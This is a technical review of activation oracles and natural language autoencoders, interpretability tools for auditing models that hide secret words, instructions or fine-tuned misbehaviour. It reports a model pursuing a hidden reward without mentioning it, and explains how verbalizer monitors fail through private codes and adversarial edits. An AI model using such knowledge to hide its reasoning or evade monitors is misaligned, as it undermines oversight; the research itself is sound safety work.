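Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, fine-tuned a language model, the verbalizer, on activations paired with questions and answers, much as developers teach models to answer questions about images. For each example, they gave the model under study a hidden instruction, such as to act like a pirate, followed by a user's message. Another model wrote questions and answers about the instruction. The verbalizer often received activations only from the conversation, not from the instruction itself. Attention carries traces of the instruction into the conversation's activations, so the verbalizer had to use those traces and could not copy the instruction's words.

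Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, turned this into a general tool. Their oracle starts as a copy of the target, and training adjusts only a small set of added weights. The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then a placeholder token for each activation, then the question. At an early layer of the oracle, software adds each target activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

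h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h. If h has length 10 and v has length 400, the software adds v divided by 40. The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target's activation but not its length.

The training set has about a million examples of three types. Some are Pan's questions about hidden instructions. Others are yes-or-no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. In the remaining 60 percent or so, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations in the original text. This task needs no human labels, so more text can provide more examples, but it also directly trains the oracle to recover nearby words.

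### Secret words and hidden training

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the oracles could report knowledge that fine-tuning had put into a target model's weights, although the oracles had trained only on activations from the original model. In the secret-word task, each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about one word, such as "moon", without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. Always guessing the same one of the 20 words would score 5 percent, so the oracle was clearly getting some information about the word from the activations, though its answer was usually wrong.

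The margin was smaller on a task in which Llama 3.3 70B decodes a scrambled instruction in its prompt and follows it without revealing what it says. The oracle scored 59 percent and the best earlier interpretability method scored 52 percent. Prompting Llama itself in the right way worked better than either.

Another test measured how well the oracles could reveal what fine-tuning had changed in models that gave risky financial advice, bad medical advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. An oracle read the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on an innocuous prompt, and an auditing program used the oracle's answers to form a hypothesis about the change. The average grade was 2 out of 5, the same as for an earlier method. A grade of 2 means the auditor identified the subject, such as finance, but not that something was wrong with the model's behavior.

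### Text inversion and borrowed knowledge

Suppose an oracle reads an activation from the champagne prompt and answers that the country is France. The activation may represent France, or the oracle may have recovered the word "champagne" from it and worked out the country itself. Recovering the input is called text inversion, and it is of little use to anyone who already has the prompt.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if it can be learned by inspecting a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They first used a benchmark from earlier work on verbalizers that asks for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. They compared Pan's method with Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model that hasn't been trained to interpret activations. As a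 control, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the input text and the question but no activations.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pan's method | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither verbalizer beat the control, so high accuracy on this benchmark is no evidence of access to privileged information.

Li and colleagues then checked whether text inversion could produce such scores. They trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations at layer 15, then gave the imperfect reconstruction to an ordinary Llama along with the question. Accuracy across the six types of fact again averaged 0.64. The activations evidently hold enough of the input for text inversion to reach this score, though this doesn't prove that Pan's verbalizer works that way.

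To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, one experiment fine-tuned targets on biographies of invented people. The verbalizer was given activations from text that contained a person's name and had to produce facts such as the person's country or favourite food. In the first version of the dataset, the facts fitted the stereotypes attached to the names. The second version shuffled the facts among the people, and the third used made-up names for both the people and the answers. Averaged over six attributes, Pan's method was right 33 percent of the time on the first version, 3.5 percent on the second and never on the third.

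The low scores have more than one explanation. The activations at a person's name may not contain the person's favourite food, in which case no verbalizer could report it. Karvonen and colleagues note that linear probes reached only 25 percent on a related dataset. They also note that the target models they fine-tuned answered open questions about the people well but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

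When the verbalizer read activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones, so it was apparently guessing from the names.

Li and colleagues also ran the reverse test, teaching the verbalizer about made-up people the target knew nothing about. A faithful verbalizer should then score zero, because the target has no facts about these people to read. Pan's method averaged 27 percent, ranging from 12 to 45 percent depending on the attribute. In a similar test where the target did know the facts, it averaged 24 percent. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so a verbalizer that had learned only the list of answers could get 10 percent or more by guessing. Even so, whether the target knew the facts seems to have made little difference to the score.

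Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the shuffled dataset. Training on their full mixture raised accuracy on open models from about 5 to about 14 percent. This suggests that broader training helps oracles read some of what fine-tuning has added. Accuracy was higher with Claude Haiku 3.5, at 35 percent, but the choice of training data made no clear difference there.

An oracle can also mislead when it does use the activation, because it can make inferences that the target did not. In its summary of the project, Anthropic describes a target that represents several facts about a user, but not that the user is Irish. An oracle could combine these clues and report "Irish". The same problem arose with the tuned lens, but an oracle is a whole language model and can combine clues in far more complicated ways.

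### Oracles on safety problems

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested the released oracles on problems closer to those an investigator would face, in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*. About half of the oracles' free-text answers were too vague to check. When asked what number the target model was about to give in an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept giving the same few numbers, including 10 and 12, even when the true answer was 138 or −8,369.

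One of their experiments kept the text the same while changing what came before it. The target worked on problems that were either complete or lacked a key fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. The researchers found 54 fragments of its reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that could appear in either case, and gave the oracle only the activations from those fragments. For 53 of them, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions, and it never identified what was missing. We would expect this from a verbalizer that reads only the nearby words. But if the target didn't detect the gap, its activations may have contained no information about it.

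In another experiment, the target stopped in the middle of a calculation to reconsider, and the oracle had to explain why. About 10 percent of its answers were correct and specific. That fell to about 5 percent once the researchers removed cases where a language model could answer correctly from the preceding text. They also edited the target's earlier reasoning to give it a different reason to reconsider, without changing the tokens at the position the oracle read. Some of the oracle's answers changed to match the new reason, but all of these repeated a keyword from just before that position.

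Knowledge shared between the two models was a problem when the target was a Chinese model that avoids politically censored topics. The oracle, a copy of the same model, could describe what the target was withholding, but on some topics it revealed more when it received no activations, apparently because training it to answer questions had weakened its censorship.

The oracles did better when the researchers nudged the target towards talking like a pirate. They detected the nudge even when it was weak enough that the target's text still looked normal, which is hard to explain by text inversion. They also chose the right reason for reconsidering from four options 66 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a model that saw only the text. There were just 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers.

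### AObench and better training

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to fix some of these problems. They suspected that Pan's questions encourage vagueness and guessing, because the answers are often hard to find in the activations. To replace those questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. They also gave the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, trained it on text the target had written, and doubled the strength of the injected activations.

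To measure the effect, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of eleven evaluations covering areas such as secret words, flattery of the user, arithmetic, vagueness and invented details. The overall score, adjusted so that chance is zero, rose from 0.244 for Karvonen's recipe to 0.435 for the full new recipe. The new questions alone brought it to 0.310, the largest single gain. Bauer and colleagues also report a substantial improvement on the evaluation most relevant to faithfulness, which gives the oracle activations from identical tokens in different contexts and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully.

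They also argue that earlier tests were too harsh. Oracles built on Qwen models often answer "No" whatever the question. On a test of whether the target was flattering the user, Karvonen's oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, which is chance, but when they ranked cases by the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No", the AUROC was 0.83. Jakkli and colleagues had found an AUROC of only 0.60 on a similar task, but they used 20 prompts and a larger model, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The oracle also explained why the target reconsiders better when given activations from more positions. Its grade rose from 1.26 out of 5 with one activation to 2.10 with 50, which was better than the same base model did with the full text.

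Bauer and colleagues report a result in a footnote that could matter more than any of these. They trained a control model on the same objective as the oracle, but gave it all the preceding text instead of the activations, and it performed about as well. They ran this test early in the project and don't regard it as strong evidence. If the result held up across tasks, they say, oracles could still show what a particular activation contains, but they would be no more useful than the text for monitoring a model.

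### Calibrated answers

An oracle usually gives its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) asked whether a user could tell the right answers from the wrong ones. They used the secret-word task and took activations from the last ten tokens of the prompt, before the target had given any hints. The text was the same for all 20 words, so an oracle without the activations could be right at most one time in 20.

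Their main measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into ten bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Suppose an oracle gives half of its answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 70 percent of those right, and gives the other half with 30 percent confidence and gets 30 percent right. Its ECE is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0, or 10 percent.

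The best general method for estimating confidence in a free-text answer was to ask the oracle the same question 20 times with some randomness and take the share of the most common answer. The table shows the results at a sampling temperature of 1.0, a common setting for that randomness. The last column shows the results when the oracle had to choose among the 20 possible words.

| Oracle | Free-text accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy with a list |
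|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.2% | 5.7% | 0.83 | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 22.5% | 14.7% | 0.85 | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.9% | 17.7% | 0.72 | 59.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.9% | 13.4% | 0.89 | 55.0% |

An oracle can have a low ECE even when its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to believe. One that is right 40 percent of the time and always reports 40 percent confidence has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones is 0.5, no better than chance. The Qwen3-8B oracle does well on both measures. Asking the oracles to state their confidence as a number failed for all four, and the Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" nearly every time.

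Bauer and colleagues used the same kind of agreement as a filter. On their version of the secret-word task, 46.6 percent of answers were correct. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3 percent were correct, but this left only 19.4 percent of the cases.

Agreement measures the oracle's consistency, but an oracle that guesses from the input text or its own knowledge can also be consistent. On the currency questions, a verbalizer could be accurate and perfectly calibrated without learning anything about the target. The secret-word task rules this out because the text can't supply the right answer. An auditor searching for an unknown goal has no known secrets to check the calibration against. In that situation, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using confidence mainly to decide which answers to examine first.

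### Blind spots

The gains from providing a list show that an oracle's free-text answer can omit information the oracle has extracted from the activations. Most wrong free-text answers contained none of the 20 words and were generic, such as "secret" or "password". When Torrielli and colleagues had the oracle choose from the list in those cases, it picked the right word a third to a half of the time.

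Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training can make such omissions systematic. They trained oracles on activations from versions of Qwen3-8B that were hiding a word. In the setting with the clearest effect, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for oracles trained on models hiding a different word and 35 percent for those trained on a model hiding the same word. They had expected each oracle to become best at reading the model it was trained on.

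The 94 percent is probably too high as a measure of privileged information, because the activations came from the targets' replies, and some of those replies contained clues that would let a person guess the word. Those clues don't explain the drop to 35 percent, since all the oracles were given the same test.

Even in oracles that failed to name the secret word, linear probes on the late layers identified it well above chance. Undoing the changes that training had made to layers 18 to 23 partly restored the oracles' ability to answer. One plausible cause is that the secret was present throughout training but was never the answer to a question, so the oracles learned to disregard it. Bauer and colleagues propose training oracles directly on fine-tuned models to make them better at finding what fine-tuning changed, but an oracle trained this way may report nothing unusual because it has learned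 to ignore what the auditor is looking for.

### Rewarding recovery of the source text

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, address invented details by using separate models to read the activation and to answer questions. Their method, AVPO, trains one model to reconstruct the target model's input from the activation at the last token, without seeing any question. A second model then answers questions from the reconstruction alone. Users can inspect the reconstruction and tell whether a wrong answer came from it or from the second model.

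After ordinary training on reconstruction, they sampled several reconstructions of each text and trained the model to prefer those with a higher reward:

R = 0.35 G + 0.35 D + 0.30 A

G and D measure how well questions about the text's gist and details, respectively, can be answered from the reconstruction. A is the F1 score for how well the names and numbers in the reconstruction match those in the source, and it is lowered by both omissions and additions.

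With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, AVPO's combined score for gist and detail was 0.61, compared with 0.48 for Pan's method and 0.42 for an activation oracle. The model that judged gist and detail had also supplied the rewards for them, which may favour AVPO. Another model or simple rules scored the summaries of patients' notes. In these, AVPO invented a patient's name in 10 percent of cases, while three question-answering verbalizers did so in 87 to 99 percent. AVPO gave the right name in only 3 percent, so it mostly avoided errors by leaving names out. Without preference training, the reconstruction model invented names in only 6 percent of cases, so the improvement came before that training. Preference training lowered accuracy on the patient's sex from 96 to 70 percent, the same accuracy as a model that received no information about the patient.

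AVPO is designed to invert text. A perfect copy of the input earns the highest reward, and reporting something the target inferred earns nothing extra. Suppose the input mentions the Eiffel Tower and the target has inferred "France", which isn't in the text. If each name counts once, a readout that gives only "Eiffel Tower" has an A of 1. Adding "France" lowers precision to 1/2 and leaves recall at 1, so A falls to 2/3 and the total reward drops by 0.1. The reward treats a correctly reported hidden step as a made-up detail. It would also penalize a readout for reporting that the target had misread its input, which an investigator would want to know.

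AVPO can still be faithful in the limited sense that a detail in its output was recoverable from the activation. That makes it useful for studying how much of a text survives at a given layer, or what someone's stored activations might leak. But its scores don't measure what the target model inferred from the text or whether it used the details, and "fewer hallucinations" here means only fewer departures from the source text.

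### Testing for privileged information

A test of privileged information needs questions whose answers can't be worked out from the text. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on verbalizers trained by reconstructing activations, argues that a monitor that reads activations could outperform one that reads the transcript only on such secrets. Experimenters should confirm that each question meets this condition by giving the text to a model of the same ability, preferably with the same training as the verbalizer, as in the control by Bauer and colleagues.

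The verbalizer must also be unable to give the target's answer without the target's activations. Fine-tuning only the target on the relevant facts achieves this. Li and colleagues also suggest using natural cases where the two models answer the same question differently, and checking whether the target's activations change the verbalizer's answer to match the target's.

A particularly clean control is to keep the text fixed and change the model. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a verbalizer gave three different answers when the same messages were run through three models with different secret words. Text inversion can't explain the differences, because the text was identical. An evaluation should also count false alarms. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that for one base model, descriptions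 of models with other secrets mentioned "book" 40 percent of the time, so correctly naming "book" for the model that hides it is weak evidence.

If the verbalizer fails, a probe can help show whether the activation contained the information. If the verbalizer succeeds, the experimenters still need to find out whether the target had reached the conclusion or the verbalizer inferred it from clues. On the champagne prompt, they could swap the direction for France with the one for Japan in the target's activation. If the verbalizer's answer changed to Japan and the target's own answer changed to Tokyo, both answers would depend on the swapped direction. If only the verbalizer's answer changed, it would be reading something that the target wasn't using for that question.

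## Natural language autoencoders, judged by rebuilding the activation

Oracles train on questions whose answers researchers already know, but researchers don't know most of what an activation holds. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) trains without questions. One model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in English, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Both train to reduce the reconstruction error. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method.

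Each activation is the target for its own reconstruction. The score only compares these two lists of numbers, so this part of the training never checks whether a sentence is true.

### The round trip

Both models start as copies of the target. Software puts the activation into the verbalizer's prompt where a token's vector would normally go, and the verbalizer writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the target's layers up to the one under study. It reads the passages, and an affine map turns its last activation into an estimate of the original. If AV(h) is the description of activation h and AR is the reconstructor, the loss is

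L = E[ ‖h − AR(AV(h))‖² ]

and the fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from h̄ and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

Training uses ordinary regression for the reconstructor and reinforcement learning for the verbalizer, because the error can't be backpropagated through the verbalizer's choice of words. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the descriptions that lead to smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

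An untrained copy of the target writes nonsense when given a middle-layer activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one, then trained both models on these guesses. This brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on two servers with eight GPUs each.

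FVE weights each part of an activation by how much it varies, not by how much the model depends on it. In the experiments with the Jacobian lens, about 6 to 7 percent of a concept vector's variance largely determined whether the model could report the concept. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 could miss a part of that size entirely. An independent experimenter trained an NLA on Qwen 3.6 27B and split its reconstruction into the parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part was close to its final quality from the start, and about 95 percent of the later gain came from outside. So a rise in FVE may have little to do with the concepts that a lens can name.

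### Recoding every description

Suppose a verbalizer writes "France" when the activation represents France and "Japan" when it represents Japan. Now exchange the two words in everything it writes, and have the reconstructor exchange them back before it starts work. If σ is the exchange, the round trip becomes

AR( σ⁻¹( σ( AV(h) ) ) ) = AR( AV(h) )

The reconstructions, the loss and the FVE all stay the same, but someone who reads the description of the champagne prompt would now wrongly conclude that the activation represents Japan. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that all three stay the same under every reversible recoding, including ones that turn English into gibberish. So no FVE, however high, guarantees that a description is accurate.

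The proof covers only the reconstruction score, but Anthropic's training also uses a KL penalty, which lowers the verbalizer's reward when its writing drifts from how it wrote after the warm start. A verbalizer that had learned to write "France" would lose reward by switching to "Japan". The penalty ties words to meanings, but those meanings come from Claude's guesses about a text, made without seeing the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the reconstruction objective requires the text to be readable or related to the activation. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising.

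A description can also be wrong without any code. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives a hypothetical description which says that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the right region. If so, replacing the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words moved the reconstruction.

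### Anthropic's checks

To look for hidden codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, and the gap between the original and rewritten descriptions did not widen during training. Removing contradictory claims or cutting a description to two or three sentences lowered the FVE much more, but those edits also remove information.

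These results are evidence against a code that depends on exact wording or order. They would not reveal the swap of France and Japan, because a rewrite that preserves meaning also preserves any false claim in the text. A French translation would turn "Japan" into "Japon", and the reconstructor could still decode it.

To measure accuracy, the team had Claude Haiku 4.5 split descriptions of ordinary text into claims and compare each claim with the text. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the text supported 64 percent of the claims about themes, 28 percent of those about named people and things, and 24 percent of those about details such as quotations. Most false claims were related to the subject. For a passage about a dynasty, for example, the NLA might name a king from that dynasty whom the passage never mentions.

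Training improved the descriptions on some measures but not on others. On five tests with known answers, they became more useful as the FVE rose, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 percent. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural language autoencoders*, presents this growth in informativeness as the more important result. But the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, and the quality of the writing declined. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that a model given the full text would probably have done well on the five tests. The gains are therefore not evidence that the descriptions reveal anything beyond the input.

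They also deleted claims one at a time to see how much the reconstruction error grew. On average, the error grew more when they deleted true claims than false ones, and more for false claims related to the text than for unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to judge whether a single claim was true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* adds that the same order would appear if the error measured closeness to the right region. If the error measured truth, a false claim about the right dynasty should be no more useful than a false claim about cooking. All the deleted claims described the input, so the test doesn't show how claims about what the model is doing affect the reconstruction.

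Repetition was a better guide, as claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The team gives these claims more weight in practice. This is sensible, but a verbalizer that fills in details to fit a theme could produce the same false claim at every token where the theme is present.

### Steering with an edited description

The reconstructor also makes causal tests possible. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They then passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activation:

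Δ = AR(edited) − AR(original)

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

With a large enough strength α, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Haiku 3.5 with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning.

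The direction might just make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it was planning. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and the model gave even numbers without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalized. Although the edit named no number, the resulting vector made odd answers much more common, and was more effective than a random vector. They conclude that the description captures a belief that comes before the choice of number. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and the model responds as if that content were in its prompt. The behaviour was also brittle, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

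Both experiments test only the part of the description that the researchers edited. The steering worked even though the description of the couplet also quoted lines that weren't in the prompt, such as one about an animal that ate the carrot quickly.

### Starting from false descriptions

If the score doesn't distinguish a true description from a false one, the warm start matters a lot. Researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, using Anthropic's released code and 20,000 documents. For the warm start, Claude wrote its usual guesses in one run and false statements related to the text in another. The table gives the FVE and the share of claims that Claude Opus 4.8 judged plausible, meaning true of the text or of the world.

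| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from falsehoods almost matched the normal NLA on reconstruction, yet 99.3 percent of its claims remained implausible. Reinforcement learning made this NLA slightly more accurate but made the normal one much less accurate, even though the normal one's FVE rose. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* cites the result as an observed case of what its proof allows, though the two NLAs are not exact recodings of each other.

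Reinforcement learning can stop the verbalizer from repeating what the warm start taught it. In a separate run, every guess ended with the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 steps. The sentence is the same for every activation, so it takes up space in a description of limited length without helping the reconstructor. But a false claim that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, and training does not penalize it for being false.

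The experimenters suggest two ways that mostly false text could support a good reconstruction. The first is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction's quality. Even when Claude tried to write only falsehoods, it almost always quoted the snippet's last word correctly, and other work found that the passage about the last token matters far more than the rest. In support of this explanation, an NLA trained only on that final passage reached an FVE of 0.67, close to the full version's 0.70.

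The second explanation is that the false claims follow a pattern. A verbalizer might invent one kind of book for texts about exercise and another for texts about music, and the reconstructor could learn which kind goes with which subject. The false claims would then be informative in the same way as the exchanged names of France and Japan. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment does not show how much each contributes.

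Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and 20,000 documents is a fifth of what Anthropic used for the same model. The Opus 4.6 NLA makes many more accurate claims, so the 7.6 percent should not be taken as typical of large models. The two sets of figures can't be compared exactly because they came from different judges. Yet the Opus NLA's FVE is only 0.61, lower than that of either small NLA. FVE is therefore a poor guide to accuracy when comparing NLAs for different models, including larger ones.

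### Passing by gist

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined what a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B relies on. A language model changed one specific claim at a time in the NLA's descriptions to a false alternative. The original descriptions had a reconstruction score of 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only about 2 percent of the 1,517 claims.

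This is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. In a control where a topic was certainly in the activation, the test recovered it only 28 percent of the time. But rewriting whole descriptions gave consistent results. The score was still 0.75 after paraphrasing and 0.72 after masking words such as "the" and "of", but fell to 0.04 after masking the content words. Dingeto concludes that the score depends on the gist of the text.

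The independent experimenter who worked with Qwen 3.6 27B reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Replacing all the names, numbers and quotations in a description lowered the FVE by 0.22, while rewriting the topics and style lowered it by only 0.07. The difference was even larger with Anthropic's released models (0.39 versus 0.10). Yet a judge found that about 90 percent of the specific claims in the descriptions from the experimenter's own NLA had no support in the text.

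This could be because the edits remove different amounts of information about the subject. If a description names Bing Maps, Redmond and three other things associated with Microsoft, changing one leaves four that still indicate the subject, while changing all five removes it. The names can together convey the gist even if any one of them could be dropped, and even if most of them never appeared in the text.

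Some of the gist may not come from the activation. The reconstructor reportedly does about as well with a description from a language model given the text but not the activation as it does with the verbalizer's description. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* also cites work by Anurin, who concluded that released NLAs largely summarize their input. The FVE formula compares an NLA with a system that always returns the average activation. A description written from the text alone would be a more informative baseline, just as the average output distribution is for the tuned lens.

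Gist is enough to recognize a text but not to check an account of it. The same paper tested this on 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. For each one, a model wrote a short true account and up to eight rivals that changed one or two claims. A language model read the NLA's description and chose the account that fitted it. The researcher also ran the test with a description of a different conversation, because the wording of the options can give the answer away. The gain is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the right description closes:

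gain = (score − score with wrong description) / (1 − score with wrong description)

The gain was 12 percent for Qwen and about 26 percent for Gemma 3 12B. The gain was 99.7 percent with the conversation itself instead of the description. The description helped much more when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, where knowing the general subject is usually enough.

Those accounts could all be checked against the conversation, so nobody would need an NLA for them. A further test looked at whether a hint had caused a model's answer, which the conversation doesn't settle. The models answered multiple-choice questions containing a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and the researcher ran each question again without it to compare the answers. Simple probes could partly detect the hint's influence in the activations, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma on one set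 of questions. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. The descriptions came from a single position, just before the answer, so an NLA might mention the hint elsewhere. But the information was there, and the reconstruction objective had not led the verbalizer to include it.

### Private codes

Dingeto also studied small models trained on stories built from a template. Each story had a character, a place and an object, followed by an activity and an ending. The NLA read the activation after the first three, so Dingeto knew exactly what information the activation could contain.

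In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description put her at a market with a mirror and added that she goes on to paint. The reconstruction scored 0.94. Changing the correct name "Mia" in the description lowered the score by only 0.01, but changing "market", "mirror" or "paint" lowered it by 0.10 to 0.14. The story had not yet mentioned her activity, so the activation couldn't contain it. The verbalizer was using "paint" to encode something else, which the reconstructor had learned to decode.

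Such codes appeared in all five runs with standard training. To show that they were private, Dingeto gave the descriptions to another reconstructor that had never trained on the pair's texts. The share of coded claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect. The recoding argument therefore applies in practice, even when no one has designed a code.

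The evidence from larger NLAs is weaker. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compared how well two reconstructors picked out true accounts using the same descriptions. For Qwen, the verbalizer's own reconstructor had no advantage over the one from the Gemma NLA. For Gemma, the verbalizer's own reconstructor had a gain about 12 percentage points higher, but only when the true account kept its original wording. Neither NLA separated true accounts from false ones well, so private codes can't be the main reason for that failure.

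### Rewarding facts

Dingeto tried to fix this by rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose, but the audit of individual claims showed no improvement, because the verbalizer had raised its reward by merging and rearranging its sentences.

The experimenter who used Qwen 3.6 27B instead added a reward for accuracy. A program finds the names and numbers in a description and calculates the share that also appear in the source text. If a description mentions Jake and 17 but the text contains only Jake, the share is 0.5.

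| Further training steps | Names and numbers found in the text | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 0.413 |
| 400 | 26.8% | 0.417 |
| 800 | 41.7% | 0.419 |

Accuracy more than tripled without making reconstruction worse. Ten language-model judges preferred the new descriptions 83.6 percent of the time. In an earlier comparison, they preferred descriptions produced after the standard reinforcement learning to those produced before it only 54.5 percent of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. The result fits the recoding argument well, because many different texts allow equally good reconstructions and an additional reward can select more accurate ones.

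But like AVPO's reward, the new reward measures agreement with the input, so it counts a correctly reported intermediate step that the input doesn't mention, such as "France", as an error. A description that attaches the right name to a false statement still receives the full reward. After training, more than half of the names and numbers were still missing from the descriptions, and the experiment covered only one model.

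### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's own remedy leaves the reward alone and trains the target model. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear predictors to a middle layer during training. They have to recover chosen facts from the activation, such as which of 64 common words occurred recently in the text. The model minimizes

L = L(language modelling) + w × L(predictors)

where w sets how much the predictors count. After training, Dingeto sets the predictors aside and fits new probes and a new NLA, so the results don't depend on a reader that adapted together with the model.

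In the template stories, the new NLAs were nearly always right about the chosen facts, and the private codes disappeared. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats. Dingeto then continued training Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, with and without RECAP.

| Pythia-160M | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of new probes for the chosen words | 0.77–0.80 | 0.97–0.99 |
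| Words in the NLA's descriptions that were in the text | 6% | 44% |
| AUROC of a probe separating true from false claims | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Same, after an adversary's edits | 0.51 | 0.95 |

For the last row, an adversary replaced a true word in each description with the false word that hurt the reconstruction score least. This avoided about 87 percent of the penalty from a random false word, so the score could barely detect false words. The probe still worked on the RECAP model because editing the description doesn't change the activation.

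The penalty for 64 words was 0.010 nats, indistinguishable from zero, but it rose to 0.14–0.20 nats for 512 words. The NLA itself remained unreliable. More than half of the words it gave were false, and the reconstruction still depended on many of them. Larger readers and a direct reward for truth did not solve this problem, so Dingeto recommends relying on the probe and treating the description as a source of claims to check.

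RECAP produces a different model and measures that one, rather than measuring the original model better. A developer who uses it throughout training may not mind, because the altered model is the one people will use. It is little help to someone investigating a finished model, because, as Dingeto notes, it can't be applied to frozen weights. The investigator could train the model further, but it might then no longer behave in the way that prompted the investigation. The effect also fades if training continues without the predictors. After 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning without them, the accuracy of a probe that identified a particular earlier word fell from 99 to 32 percent.

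Even in the altered model, a fact can be readable without being used. The predictors reward the model for storing the fact, whether or not later layers use it. Dingeto found that changing the chosen content in the activations hardly affected the model's behaviour. A readout could therefore describe an activation accurately but report information that the model stores only because of the predictors.

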